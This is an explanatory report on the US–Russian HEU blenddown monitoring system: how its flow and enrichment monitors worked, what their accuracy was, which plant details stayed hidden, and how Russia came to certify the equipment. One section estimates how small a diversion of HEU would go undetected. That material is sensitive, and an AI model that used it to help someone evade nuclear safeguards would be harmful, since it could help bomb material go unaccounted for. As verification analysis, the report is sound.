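Here w is the flow of uranium-235 in grams per second, u is the speed of the gas in meters per second, and C is the mass of uranium-235 in grams per meter of pipe. At 0.5 meters per second, gas with 0.35 grams of uranium-235 per meter carries 0.175 grams of it per second.

March-Leuba, Uckan and colleagues (1998), in *Calibration Measurements Using the ORNL Fissile Mass Flow Monitor*, tested the method at USEC's Paducah plant in Kentucky, on a loop of gas enriched to about 1.5 percent. They put one set of detectors about 1 meter from the source and another about 3 meters from it. The burst was much weaker at the farther set because more of the fragments had decayed by then, but the two sets gave nearly the same speed (0.49 and 0.52 meters a second) and the same 0.35 grams per meter. An error in the assumed rate of decay would probably have made the two amounts differ.

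Deposits on the pipe wall are a serious problem for enrichment monitors but have little effect on this flow monitor. This is because a deposit near the detectors adds a constant background, while the software looks for a burst that arrives after a delay.

### Finding the burst

The bursts are faint. In one Paducah measurement, the detectors registered roughly 165 to 185 counts a second, most of them background from the room. The count also jumped as soon as the shutter opened, seconds before any fragments could have arrived, because neutrons produce gamma rays in the material around the pipe.

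Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues (1999), in *Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown*, explain how the software picks out the burst. Every minute it takes a new 60-second block of counts, N, and adds it to a running average, M:

M_new = [(τ − 1) × M_old + N] / τ

The time constant τ, in minutes, sets how slowly the average changes. The software keeps two averages, one with a short τ and one with a long τ. Over hours of data, random noise mostly cancels out, but the burst remains because it comes at the same point in every block.

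The software then compares the average with a library of predicted curves, one for each possible gas speed. The predictions allow for the decay of the fragments, their losses to the wall and the way the gas flows. In slow, smooth flow, gas in the middle of a pipe moves at twice the average speed and gas at the wall hardly moves, so a burst spreads out as it travels. Fast, turbulent gas keeps it more compact. For each trial speed u, the software finds the backgrounds and the amount of uranium-235 that make the squared error smallest:

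error(u) = ∫ W(t) × [M(t) − b − s(t) − C × P(t, u)]² dt

The constant b is the steady background, and s(t) is the background that rises and falls with the shutter. P(t, u) is the predicted burst for one gram of uranium-235 per meter. W(t) is 0 while the shutter is moving and 1 otherwise, so the fit excludes data from when the shutter is only partly open. The measured speed is the one with the smallest error, and the value of C at that speed is the measured amount of uranium-235.

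This procedure always produces a best fit, even if the pipe is empty and the counts are only noise. The software therefore calculates the error again with C set to zero and compares the two errors using an F-test, a standard statistical method. If the fit is much worse without a burst, the software reports high confidence that uranium-235 is flowing. If it is only slightly worse, noise could explain the data. High confidence means only that the flow is not zero, and the flow figure could still be quite inaccurate.

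At Paducah, the measured flow and the confidence fell to about zero when someone closed a valve, and both recovered when it reopened. In another test, the enrichment of the gas drifted down from about 1.5 to 1.1 percent while the total flow stayed constant. The measured uranium-235 flow fell by about 30 percent, close to the 27 percent expected from the change in enrichment.

The averaging also slows the monitor's response. With a 60-minute time constant, for example, data from before a stoppage would still make up 37 percent of the average an hour later. The short average would show a brief interruption sooner, but it is noisier.

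### Following the HEU into the product pipe

Flow readings on three pipes do not prove that the pipes are connected. HEU could in principle flow past its monitor into a storage tank, while LEU from another part of the plant flowed past the product monitor. To rule this out, the flow monitor also checks the product pipe for fragments from the HEU pipe.

Some fragments last long enough to pass through the blend point. Mixing blurs the individual bursts, especially if the gas also passes through pumps, so the monitor adds a slower pattern. The HEU shutter opens and closes every 5 to 10 seconds for ten minutes, then stays shut for ten minutes. If HEU is reaching the product pipe, the detectors there will count slightly more gamma rays for ten minutes and then slightly fewer for ten minutes, delayed by the time the gas takes to travel between the two points.

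The difference is small because the HEU mixes with about 30 times as much blendstock. Neutrons from the HEU source could also reach the product detectors directly and produce a similar pattern, so the software uses only counts taken when all the shutters are closed. It averages the counts from minutes 1, 21, 41 and so on, and does the same for each of the other 19 minutes in the 20-minute cycle.

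The software then tests whether these 20 averages vary more than randomness in the counts would explain, and how well a square wave, ten minutes high and ten minutes low, fits them. Each test gives a confidence level, and the software multiplies the two, so two results of 80 percent give an overall figure of 64 percent.

In a Paducah trial, the difference between the high and low periods was 98 counts, more than seven times its uncertainty, and the reported confidence was 100 percent. But all the gas in that loop was about 1.5 percent enriched, so the trial did not involve diluting HEU.

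Tracing is good evidence against a swap, since LEU from elsewhere would not contain the fragments. It is weaker evidence about quantity. If half the HEU were diverted after passing its monitor, the other half would still carry the pattern into the product pipe at half the strength, and with enough averaging the pattern could still be detected with high confidence.

### A worked balance

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that all three pipes have an inner diameter of 100 millimeters and contain UF6 gas at 50 Torr and 300 kelvin. One meter of pipe holds 7.85 liters of gas. At a density of 0.94 grams per liter, that is 7.4 grams of UF6, about two thirds of which is uranium. Each meter therefore contains about 5 grams of uranium, whatever the enrichment. At 90 percent enrichment, 4.5 grams of this is uranium-235.

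| Pipe | Enrichment | Uranium-235 per meter | Speed | Uranium-235 flow | Zelenogorsk speed range | Zelenogorsk flow range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 90% | 4.5 g | 0.10 m/s | 0.45 g/s | 0.02–0.2 m/s | 0.10–1.0 g/s |
| Blendstock | 1.5% | 0.075 g | 2.95 m/s | 0.22 g/s | 1–5 m/s | 0.05–0.5 g/s |
| LEU product | 4.4% | 0.22 g | 3.05 m/s | 0.67 g/s | 1–5 m/s | 0.15–1.5 g/s |

The two inputs add up to 0.67 grams of uranium-235 a second, which matches the output. Every speed and flow in the example is within the range that the Zelenogorsk monitor was designed to measure in pipes with an outer diameter of 108 millimeters and gas at 50 to 60 Torr. The example is also close to the typical blend-point flows of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 grams a second that March-Leuba and colleagues list in their account of the Paducah demonstration.

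A blend point running at this rate all year would dilute about 16 tonnes of HEU. GAO reports that Novouralsk was due to blend 12 tonnes in 1999.

Because the pipes have the same diameter, pressure and temperature, the blending ratio can also be calculated from the input speeds. The result, 2.95 / 0.10 = 29.5, agrees with the earlier calculation from the three enrichments. If the two results disagreed, either an instrument would be wrong or the gas would not be going where the host had said.

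### Accuracy on paper and in the plants

The Zelenogorsk specification gives an uncertainty of 5 percent for speed but 25 percent for uranium-235 flow. GAO, citing equipment specifications, gave a figure of 20 percent in 1999. Speed is easier to measure because the calculation needs only a distance and a time. To calculate the amount of uranium-235, the software also needs the strength of the neutron source, the share of fragments lost to the wall and the efficiency of the detectors. A computer model of the equipment, which Oak Ridge checked against laboratory tests, supplies much of this information.

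If the californium source were 10 percent weaker than the software assumed, the flow reading would be 10 percent too low. The source's strength matters for trust as well as accuracy because, according to Timbie, Russia supplied the radioactive sources. Staff replaced the californium every two to three years and checked each new source on site. *Implementation of the Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Source Verification and Confirmation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2007) describes a neutron detector that measured a source in 10 seconds with an uncertainty of no more than 1.5 percent. A camera let the team read the source's identification number from a distance.

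Californium-252 has a half-life of about 2.65 years, so a source loses about 41 percent of its strength in two years. Even if the software corrects for this, the monitor needs more time to get a good reading from the weaker signal. Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues (2005) write in *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor and Its Implementation* that this time is proportional to the background divided by the square of the signal. If the background is unchanged, a reading with a two-year-old source would therefore take almost three times as long as one with a new source.

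Blendstock is the hardest of the three gases to measure. In the example, it has a sixtieth as much uranium-235 per meter as the HEU, and it passes the source about 30 times as fast. More californium would have strengthened the signal, but the plants' radiation limits ruled that out. At Seversk, the engineers instead added more detectors and used pipes about 20 centimeters wide for the blendstock and the product, twice the usual width. The plant had to modify its own pipes for this. At the same flow and pressure, gas moves a quarter as fast through a pipe twice as wide, so it spends longer near the source and picks up more fragments.

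GAO reports that the first installation, at Novouralsk in early 1999, measured enrichment accurately but needed adjustment to measure the amount of LEU properly. An Oak Ridge paper, *Commissioning Measurements and Experience*, describes what was probably the same problem. The plant had a main blending line and a reserve line, each with its own BDMS. Each flow monitor worked on its own, but both failed when they were switched on together. Strong electromagnetic interference at the blend point was creating false signals in the cable that synchronized the two systems, so their shutters moved out of step. Oak Ridge reproduced the fault in its laboratory and fixed it with hardware and software changes during a visit on June 9–11, 1999.

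In their conference paper that July, March-Leuba and colleagues wrote that the system had been operational since February 2 and was performing as expected. They did not mention a failure that took four months to fix. The fault was hard to foresee, though, because it appeared only when both systems were running in the plant's electrical environment.

The best published results are from Seversk, where the BDMS went into service in February 2005. Uckan and colleagues compared its uranium-235 flows with the plant's own measurements and found differences of 1.5 percent for HEU, 8.8 percent for blendstock and 0.2 percent for the product, all far below the 25 percent in the specification. However, the comparison was early and used the host's data as the reference. The flow monitor had no hardware failures in the roughly nine months between its installation and their report. Its tracing confidence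 ranged from 65 to 99 percent. A single 65 percent result is weak evidence, but a long run of results in this range would be much more convincing.

### What the readings could detect

A hypothetical diversion shows how the measurements support one another. Suppose the operator of the blend point in the example diverts a fifth of the HEU through a hidden branch between the HEU monitor and the junction. The product would then carry 0.58 grams of uranium-235 a second instead of 0.67. If each flow reading has an independent error of 25 percent, the difference between inputs and output is uncertain by about 0.21 grams a second, so a loss of 0.09 grams a second would be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

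The enrichment monitor would be much more useful here, because the product's enrichment would fall from 4.4 to 3.8 percent. The two input speeds, each known to within 5 percent, predict that enrichment to within about 0.2 percentage points, so a reading of 3.8 would be a clear warning. The operator could restore the enrichment to 4.4 percent by also diverting a fifth of the blendstock, but the flow monitor could then detect that the product gas was moving 20 percent more slowly than the input speeds implied.

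On these assumptions, a diversion of less than about 7 percent of the HEU would not show up in the speeds and enrichments, and errors in the enrichment reading would raise that threshold. The operator would also need to hide the extra pipe from visiting American monitors.

The 25 percent uncertainty is a bigger problem for the total amount of HEU. For 30 tonnes a year, it comes to 7.5 tonnes, equivalent to about 300 warheads at the agreement's average of 25 kilograms each. Random errors would shrink over a year of measurements, but a calibration error would affect every reading in the same direction.

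Cylinder weights are a better way to find the total. The Russian plants shipped the LEU in cylinders that held about 1.5 tonnes each. At the example's blending ratio, each cylinder would contain uranium from about 49 kilograms of HEU. If the BDMS confirms that the plant kept to the blending ratio, the total weight of the cylinders shows how much HEU went into them.

### Cylinders, seals and portable instruments

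To use the weights in this way, the United States needed evidence that the gas in each cylinder had come through the blend point. The BDMS could not provide it because its measurements stopped at the product pipe. Plant records listed what went into each cylinder, and American tags and seals helped monitors identify containers and detect tampering. As Benton and colleagues explain, American analysts compared the monitoring data with Russia's declared processing rates and accounting documents.

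GAO reports that in 1997 American monitors found that one cylinder already shipped to the United States did not meet the agreement's requirements. That October, the State Department told the Russian atomic energy ministry that it would not accept the cylinder under the agreement. GAO does not specify the unmet requirement in its unclassified report, but it cites an unverified press account that American officials were unsure whether the LEU came from warhead uranium. USEC paid for the cylinder in February 1999 under a separate commercial contract.

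The case shows that a problem with a particular cylinder could be discovered after it had left the plant. It was not a failure of the BDMS, because none was operating in Russia in 1997. At the time, the Energy Department did not always receive information about the cylinders promptly, because USEC shared its records only on request. After GAO raised the issue, the department asked for monthly reports, and the first arrived in May 1999.

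The BDMS also could not show where the HEU had been before it reached the blending plant, but other measures covered part of that route. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes how weapon parts arrived from the dismantlement sites in sealed containers. American monitors checked the seals and paperwork and measured the enrichment with portable detectors. Russian workers then cut the parts into shavings and burned them to make uranium oxide. Monitors could measure the enrichment again at both stages, and they put American seals on the canisters of oxide before the canisters went to another plant for conversion into UF6.

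Mastal and colleagues write that after workers removed a weapon part from its container, American monitors had the container measured again with the portable instruments to confirm that no HEU remained. Russian technicians operated the instruments while the Americans watched, because the monitors were not certified to work in Russian plants. The plants kept the instruments under seal between visits.

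This chain had gaps. Measuring 90 percent enrichment before and after a processing step does not prove that the uranium is the same. Seals help only while a container stays closed, and workers had to open the containers to process the uranium. At the plants that converted the oxide into UF6, monitors could measure a delivery on arrival only if they happened to be there. Energy Department and Livermore officials told GAO that their limited access prevented them from tracking the HEU through the whole process.

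The United States also could not monitor the start of the route, because it had no access to the plants where Russia dismantled warheads. Measuring enrichment could not show whether the HEU came from weapons. GAO cites an estimate that Russia had 1,270 tonnes of HEU at the end of 1994, and not all of it had been in weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory nevertheless wrote in 2013 that the program had assured both governments that the HEU came from dismantled weapons. That judgment relied on the containers, seals and documents as well as the instruments.

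This uncertainty mattered if the agreement was meant to confirm that Russia was reducing its nuclear arsenal, because only uranium from warheads would count. It mattered less if the purpose was to keep bomb material away from other states and terrorists, since diluting a tonne of weapons-grade uranium from a storage vault is as useful for that as diluting a tonne from warheads.

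## Which process details stayed hidden, and by what means

A narrow meter can keep a plant's details from inspectors in four ways. The agreement may limit which quantities the meter measures, and the meter's position limits what it can detect. Its software may discard detail before anyone sees a result, and data rules may limit who can copy the record and when. The BDMS and OLEM both used all four, but secrecy influenced the BDMS's design less than its short list of outputs suggests.

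### Limits in the agreement

The 1994 protocol allowed American monitors to measure only the concentration of uranium-235, not uranium-234 or uranium-236. The presence of uranium-236 would indicate that reactor fuel had been used to make the HEU. Timbie explains that enrichment plants concentrate uranium-234 even more readily than uranium-235 because it is lighter, so its level depends partly on how a plant enriched the uranium.

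The BDMS hardware fitted this limit, because neither its enrichment monitor nor its flow monitor could measure the minor isotopes.

The United States could still analyze the LEU it received, and Timbie writes that it did so to check the isotopes against the specifications for reactor fuel. Using the annual quantities in the blending example, an analyst could try to work back from the product to the HEU:

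h = (915p − 885b) / 30 = 30.5p − 29.5b

Here h, p and b are the percentages of uranium-236 in the HEU, the product and the blendstock. If, for illustration, the product contained 0.012 percent and the blendstock 0.002 percent, the HEU would contain about 0.31 percent. If the blendstock contained 0.004 percent instead, the answer would be 0.25 percent. The analyst therefore needs an accurate figure for the blendstock. The protocol gave American monitors no right to obtain one, which made the history harder to reconstruct but did not hide it.

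The outline of that history was public anyway. GAO cites a 1998 report by the US Energy Information Administration, which noted that most of the uranium in Soviet HEU had reportedly come from the fuel of plutonium-production reactors. Some early LEU shipments contained traces of plutonium. In 1996 Russia began purifying the HEU to meet US industry standards, which would also have removed some of this evidence.

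Despite the isotope limit, the two governments agreed in December 1996 that the BDMS would measure flow as well as enrichment, according to Mastal and colleagues. Between 1995 and 1998 they signed 16 technical annexes, each setting out detailed rights for one plant or procedure. The annexes also limited monitors to agreed areas of the processing plants, where GAO says they saw some sensitive commercial information but nothing classified.

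### Limits from the instrument's position

Instruments at a blend point measure uranium after it has left the centrifuges, so a reading of 1.5 percent enrichment doesn't show whether the blendstock came from a few very good machines or many poor ones.

OLEM's position on a header pipe, which collects gas from several cascades, hides more. The gas in the header has the average enrichment of the streams that enter it, weighted by their flows:

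E = (F₁E₁ + F₂E₂ + …) / (F₁ + F₂ + …)

Suppose six cascades contribute equal flows, five at 3.5 percent enrichment and one at 3.8 percent. The meter reads 3.55 percent, as it would if all six produced 3.55 percent. This lets the host hide the performance of a new type of centrifuge in one cascade. But the inspecting party could also miss a violation, because the sixth cascade would exceed Iran's ceiling of 3.67 percent and the header reading would still look normal.

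An outsider with accurate readings on both the product and waste pipes still could not calculate a centrifuge's separation factor without knowing the number of stages. The two enrichments in Whitaker's example imply a factor of about 1.5 if the cascade has 11 stages, but 1.63 if it has 9 and 1.38 if it has 14.

Gas pressure is also less sensitive outside the cascades. In their account of the Seversk installation, Uckan and colleagues published the pressures at the BDMS, about 44 Torr in the HEU pipe and 55 Torr in the other two. They also mention, in connection with the wider pipes, that the plant had a dedicated room for the equipment. They give no security reason for the room, though it would also have kept visiting Americans away from other machinery.

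Monitors used a similar approach with weapon parts. *U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Benton, Thomas and colleagues, 1999) describes how technicians moved each part from its transport container to an empty one belonging to the plant. Measurements of both containers before and after the transfer had to show that the HEU had moved, so the Americans did not need to see the part.

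### What the software passed on

The BDMS flow monitor counted gamma rays every tenth of a second, but according to Uckan and colleagues, its software updated the figures for speed, uranium-235 flow and confidence only once a minute and based them on running averages. The computer displayed the results inside the plant, and the monitor's cabinet also had a keyboard and a printer.

The enrichment monitor saved its data to files at set intervals. At Paducah, a typo in a settings file stopped it from saving any data between May 23 and June 4, although it kept collecting data. March-Leuba and colleagues also chart daily average enrichment, which they describe as routinely available to American monitors.

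Daily averages can hide short events. If the product pipe carried uranium at 10 percent instead of 4.4 percent for half an hour, the daily average would rise only to about 4.5 percent, which would look ordinary because American customers ordered LEU at 3.6 to 4.95 percent. A two-hour average, the shortest that March-Leuba and colleagues plotted at Paducah, would reach 5.8 percent and stand out. Someone with the more frequent data would therefore learn much more about starts, stops and faults than someone who saw only the chart of daily averages.

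The engineers do not seem to have intended to hide such events. They averaged the flow data because the bursts of gamma rays were too faint to measure individually. During setup, they also needed the enrichment monitor's full spectra, taken with and without gas in the pipe, to find out how much background radiation each plant added.

OLEM also needs a detailed record, because it uses past changes in gas density to correct for deposits on the pipe wall. Its pressure and temperature history reveals some information about production. In plants that collect UF6 in chilled cylinders, drops in pressure show how often staff connect an empty cylinder. Multiplying that rate by a cylinder's capacity gives the plant's approximate output, even though OLEM does not measure flow.

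A sealed unit could do the calculation internally and release only the enrichment. This would keep the pressure history hidden, but inspectors could not check a surprising result by recalculating the background. CEMO was meant to report even less, only a yes or a no, although Baker and colleagues found that it could measure the enrichment level accurately. OLEM protects the host mainly by measuring pressure beyond the pump, where inspectors can infer little about conditions inside the centrifuges.

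### Who could take the record away

Russia closely controlled its plants' paper records. According to Mastal and colleagues, monitors could review most process data during a visit and list the forms on which the plants accounted for their uranium. The plant then sent the forms to the Russian atomic energy ministry, which checked them for classified information before releasing them. A rule agreed in November 1997 required the forms to reach the US Energy Department within two months of the visit.

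Forms that the ministry considered commercially sensitive stayed in the plant, and monitors could copy the relevant figures only by hand. Hand-copying limits how much data can leave in a five-day visit and introduces mistakes, but it hides nothing from the person doing it. Analysts in the United States checked the figures for gaps and transcription errors and gave the next team a list of questions to settle.

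These procedures could be slow. If monitors made six evenly spaced visits a year, they would not see a figure recorded just after one visit for about two months, and review could take another two. Such delays would be dangerous if the goal were to catch a country making its first bomb. They mattered less in Russia, which already had thousands of nuclear weapons. The permanent office at Novouralsk also gave monitors daily access to at least one plant.

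Mastal and colleagues describe these rules only for paper forms, and the rules may not have applied to the BDMS. In February 1999, when the first system was already in place, the two governments had not agreed on how the United States could remove and use its data. They evidently reached an agreement, because inspectors later downloaded the data periodically and analyzed it, according to *Technical solutions to nonproliferation challenges*.

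For Seversk, Uckan and colleagues published the measured flows only as percentage differences from the plant's own figures. But they also published the range of flows that the HEU monitor was designed to measure, from 0.27 to 0.54 grams of uranium-235 a second. In continuous operation at 90 percent enrichment, that is 9 to 19 tonnes of HEU a year, so any reader could estimate the plant's intended capacity.

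Inspectors also need to know that nobody has altered the data, and this can conflict with the host's wish to see what leaves its plant. *Operational Experience with an In-Line Enrichment Monitor for International Safeguards* describes an adapted version of the early Los Alamos monitor for liquid UF6 that addressed both concerns. It had a tamper-evident container and an encryption algorithm that authenticated the data. Authentication attaches a code to each record, calculated with a secret key. Someone without the key can read the record but cannot change it without detection. The plant's operator and the inspectors therefore both had access to the readings.

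The IAEA usually seals the electronics of unattended instruments, authenticates their data, and encrypts it so that outsiders cannot read it. With a meter like OLEM, encryption hides little about the plant from the operator, whose laboratory measures the enrichment anyway and whose own gauge may supply the pressure. But it does prevent the operator from seeing how the meter responds to small changes, information that would help an operator planning to cheat. The disadvantage is that an honest host cannot check for itself that the instrument sends only the agreed quantities. Neither authentication nor encryption helps if the host withholds the recordings, as Iran later did.

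### How much secrecy was designed in

American papers often call the BDMS "nonintrusive", which mostly means that the equipment measured the gas from outside the pipe. Timbie says it was mounted there to avoid disrupting Russian operations. The word is therefore weak evidence that the designers set out to protect Russian secrets.

The Russian approval process also focused on practical matters. *Certification of U.S. Instrumentation in Russian Nuclear Processing Facilities* (Mastal, Powell and colleagues, 2000) describes reviews of safety and possible effects on the plant. The committee that accepted the first system looked at its data, the radiation levels around it and evidence that blending had continued normally. None of the criteria the paper describes concerned what the readings might reveal.

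Russia took precautions against the equipment itself. Before the Seversk installation, American and Russian staff jointly inventoried 37 crates of it, and the Russian atomic energy agency carried out a 30-day security inspection. Uckan and colleagues do not explain what the inspectors looked for. A hidden sensor or transmitter would be an obvious concern, since the host's secrets are safe only if the meter contains nothing the host has not approved.

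The strongest evidence that the BDMS was not built for secrecy is how much it reported. It gave gas speeds and uranium-235 flows, which show how fast a plant is working, and industry often treats that figure as sensitive. The designers could have limited the output to the blending ratio and the tracing result, which would have confirmed dilution without revealing the quantity. But the United States was paying for a particular quantity of diluted HEU, and it already had other ways to estimate most of what the BDMS measured.

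| BDMS reading | Other American source of similar information |
|---|---|
| HEU enrichment | Portable detectors on the HEU cylinders |
| HEU and blendstock flows | Pressure readings and hole sizes at the blend point |
| Product enrichment | Analysis of the delivered LEU |
| Product flow | Weights of the filled cylinders |
| HEU traced into the product | No other instrument |

The pressure readings involved a simple device called an orifice plate, a metal disc with a hole in it that restricts the flow in a pipe. Benton and colleagues write that monitors inspected the plates before installation to find the size of the hole, put American seals on the bolts, and recorded the gas pressure on both sides. If the pressure beyond the hole is less than about 60 percent of the pressure in front of it, UF6 passes through at the speed of sound. The flow then depends only on conditions in front of the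 plate:

w = K × A × P / √T

Here w is the mass of gas flowing per second, A is the area of the hole, P and T are the gas's pressure and absolute temperature in front of the hole, and K is a constant for the gas. At 50 Torr and 300 kelvin, an ideal hole 4.4 millimeters across would pass about 0.75 grams of UF6 a second, containing 0.5 grams of uranium, the same as the HEU flow in the earlier worked example. American monitors could therefore estimate the flow without a neutron source, but only while they were in the plant.

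An analyst might still learn something about Russia's centrifuges from continuous flow readings. Timbie's figures imply that each tonne of blendstock takes about 4,500 separative work units. The blendstock flow in the worked example is about 460 tonnes a year, which takes roughly 2.1 million units. If the plant made all of it itself at a steady rate, the analyst would know how much of the plant's capacity the work occupied. The analyst could not work out the performance of a single machine from the total, because 420,000 centrifuges doing 5 units a year each would produce the same amount as 210,000 doing 10.

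The BDMS therefore kept process details hidden mostly through its position at the blend point, where the task required it to be because dilution happens there. The restriction to uranium-235 and the rules for paper records were deliberate limits on information, but both governments would probably have wanted much the same instrument without them. OLEM's engineers gave more weight to protecting the host's secrets, and placed the monitor after the pump partly because operators were concerned about pressure readings.

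## How Russia came to accept American equipment

Getting the BDMS onto every Russian blend point took eight years. Russia's atomic energy ministry agreed to the equipment in October 1996. The first set went into the Novouralsk plant in January 1999, and the third and last into Seversk in October 2004. Russian certification and arguments over the data took much longer than the agreement in principle.

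### Visits first, then a paid package

The transparency protocol of March 1994 set up a joint committee to negotiate monitoring rights. Russia delivered its first LEU in 1995, before those negotiations were finished, and American monitoring visits did not begin until February 1996. GAO found that about a third of the LEU delivered through 1998, equivalent to 17 tonnes of HEU, had left Russia without any monitoring. The State and Energy Departments said this was deliberate because they wanted the uranium out of Russia quickly. But accepting unmonitored uranium left the United States in a weak position to demand more monitoring.

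At first, American monitors were allowed to do little more than watch the work, copy records, seal containers and, at Novouralsk, ask for an occasional sample from the blend point. The plant charged the Energy Department $124,391 to analyze the 11 samples.

In October 1996 the ministry agreed to a stronger package in exchange for a $100 million advance, which USEC paid in December. The package included continuous monitoring equipment, portable uranium detectors, access to the areas where weapon parts arrived and where workers purified the oxide, and the right to watch workers cut the parts into chips.

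USEC would deduct the advance from its payments for later deliveries, so Russia would get the same total, only sooner. Still, the advance equaled more than a third of a year's enrichment income from the deal. The contract for 1997 called for LEU made from 18 tonnes of HEU. By Timbie's figures, that LEU would contain about 3.3 million separative work units, worth about $270 million at the contract's original price of $82.10 a unit.

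The United States had used the method before. According to Timbie, it advanced Russia $160 million to finance reactor fuel for Ukraine, in return for Ukraine giving up the nuclear warheads on its territory. Russia repaid that advance in LEU as well.

In February 1998 the Energy Department reported that Russia had carried out 95 percent of the measures linked to USEC's $100 million advance. The BDMS, one of the two measures GAO considered most significant, was still not in place. USEC had paid the full advance at the start, so the Americans had none of it left to withhold until the equipment was running.

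### Rights plant by plant

Of the 16 technical annexes, ten covered general matters such as seals, notice of visits and payment, and six covered particular sites:

| Site | Annex signed | Annex revised or amended |
|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | April 2, 1996 | December 20, 1996 |
| Seversk | April 2, 1996 | December 18, 1996, and February 11, 1998 |
| Zelenogorsk | December 20, 1996 | February 11, 1998 |
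| Mayak (Ozersk) | February 11, 1998 | |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | April 2, 1996 | December 20, 1996 |
| American fuel fabricators | April 2, 1996 | December 20, 1996 |

Monitoring at a site could usually start only once its annex was signed. Mayak, which turned weapon parts into oxide, began work under the agreement in 1997, but American monitors could not apply the transparency measures there until February 1998. The governments made an exception for Novouralsk, where visits began after negotiators had only initialed the annex. But new equipment generally required a revised annex, which gave the ministry another chance to object to the BDMS after agreeing to it in principle.

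The dates also show that the governments tied the two sides' rights closely together. They signed the first Russian and American site annexes on the same day, and revised them within two days of each other in the month of the advance. Russian monitors could visit the USEC plant that received the LEU and the five companies that made it into fuel, but not the reactors.

Russia rarely used these rights. GAO counted seven Russian visits to American facilities from 1996 through 1998, while Benton and colleagues describe a two-week trip to three plants in October 2005 as only the fifth Russian monitoring visit. The counts may differ because GAO counted each facility separately. By comparison, the Americans had made 184 monitoring trips to Russia by the end of 2005 and also had an office at Novouralsk.

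Russia also had less reason to worry that the LEU would be used for weapons. Portsmouth representatives told GAO that their federal license barred them from turning it into weapons-grade uranium, and the United States no longer needed new HEU for weapons. Russia's matching rights covered visits and monitoring, and accounts of the program mention no Russian instruments on American pipes.

According to *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, the negotiators wanted to avoid the rigid verification procedures of earlier treaties. This probably made the agreement easier to sign. It also left practical questions about the BDMS for later, including who would approve it and what would happen to its data.

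### Certification on Russian terms

In December 1996 the governments agreed that any monitoring equipment would have to meet all applicable Russian regulations. The United States would pay for certification, and the two sides would negotiate a separate agreement to cover the Russian plant's costs.

Russia's nuclear safety regulator, Gosatomnadzor, did not issue the most important regulation until June 1997, Mastal and colleagues write. It applied to all foreign equipment in Russian nuclear facilities and required a review of safety and operation, followed by an independent check of that review. Changes to the plant's pipes needed a separate certificate.

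Novouralsk hired SNIIP, a Russian center for testing measuring equipment, to prepare the documents. SNIIP wrote a list of requirements, which the ministry and the plant approved in May 1998. It then assessed the BDMS against them and wrote up the results as a specification, which the ministry and the plant approved that November. Another Russian institute, VNIPIET, reviewed both documents before they went to the regulator. American engineers supplied drawings, manuals and radiation certificates, but Russians set the requirements and judged whether the equipment met them.

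In between, a Russian delegation traveled to Paducah to see the equipment work. The delegation included people from the ministry, the regulator, the Novouralsk plant and VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute. Staff from Novouralsk and VNIITF practiced installing the equipment.

Mastal and colleagues date this demonstration to June 1997, but it almost certainly took place a year later. March-Leuba and colleagues say the delegation came in June 1998, and their flow measurements are dated that month. *Design considerations for instrumentation to monitor the enrichment of gaseous UF6* also places the enrichment monitor at Paducah from April to July 1998. The later date means the ministry had approved the requirements before its officials saw the equipment running.

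The demonstration also saved time. To run the BDMS at Paducah, the Americans had to meet the safety rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Russian side accepted the commission's approval in place of the acceptance tests normally required under its own regulations. The demonstration also offered some reassurance, since an American uranium plant had installed the same devices on its own pipes first.

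The regulator gave its approval in November 1998 on condition that a joint committee inspect the installation. The committee had members from the ministry, the plant, the regulator and the United States. Work at Novouralsk began on January 11, 1999. The committee first inspected the equipment without its radioactive sources, then allowed technicians to insert them and start the gas flow. After watching the calibration and reviewing the results, it signed a letter of acceptance on February 2.

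Russia supplied the radioactive sources, so it kept some control over the equipment after certification. It could have weakened the flow readings over several years by not replacing the sources, though there is no sign that it tried.

### Two years of delay

GAO reported a two-year delay at Novouralsk and gave several reasons for it, including certification and Russian concern about how the United States would use the data.

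According to a cable from the American embassy in Moscow, the two sides had still not settled this in February 1999, the month the committee accepted the equipment. They also had not agreed on what would happen if the data did not match the plant's own records.

The monitors' readings were bound to differ from the plant's records at times. If the records showed 0.50 grams of uranium-235 a second in the HEU pipe, a flow monitor accurate to within 25 percent could read anything from about 0.38 to 0.63. An American analyst might take a high reading to mean that the plant was hiding uranium and a low one to mean that it was delivering less than it claimed. The ministry had also seen the harm a dispute could do when the State Department rejected a cylinder of LEU in 1997.

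The ministry also resisted extending the equipment to other plants. In September 1998 one of its officials told GAO that he considered the Novouralsk installation a pilot test and that there were no specific plans for the other two blending plants. Energy Department officials replied that the October 1996 agreement already gave them the right to install the equipment at Novouralsk, Zelenogorsk and any future blending plant. The ministry official may have been bargaining, or may have wanted to see how the first set performed before accepting more. The Energy Department still expected the ministry to insist on new annexes for the other plants.

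March-Leuba and colleagues counted the BDMS as operational from February 2, but GAO reported in September 1999 that it had not yet gone into routine operation. Both statements can be true. The committee had accepted the equipment as safe and fit to run continuously, and it was running, but GAO, whose review ended in June, also considered the technical faults that engineers still had to fix and the annex and other agreements that the governments still had to sign.

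The BDMS was therefore measuring Russian gas for at least several months before the United States had an agreed way to use the results. GAO's distinction matters for any meter that measures only agreed quantities, because the meter may be installed and working but still be of little use to the inspecting party.

### Zelenogorsk, Seversk and the end

The Energy Department hoped to equip Zelenogorsk by the end of September 1999, but it took until February 2003. *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation at the ElectroChemical Plant* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005) describes the last part of that wait. In December 2001, after more than a month of testing, Oak Ridge packed the equipment into 32 crates and shipped it. American and plant staff checked the contents together in late February 2002, and the ministry carried out a 30-day security inspection.

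That March a Russian delegation trained at Oak Ridge to install and maintain the system, replace its sources and remove its data. The equipment was not installed for almost another year. The ministry chose a commission, which certified the system after engineers had measured the empty pipes and calibrated the equipment.

Installation went faster at Seversk. Russian staff trained at Oak Ridge in May 2004, and the equipment was installed that October, according to Uckan and colleagues. GAO had reported in 1999 that there was no agreement to install anything at Seversk, so the ministry had clearly changed its position by then.

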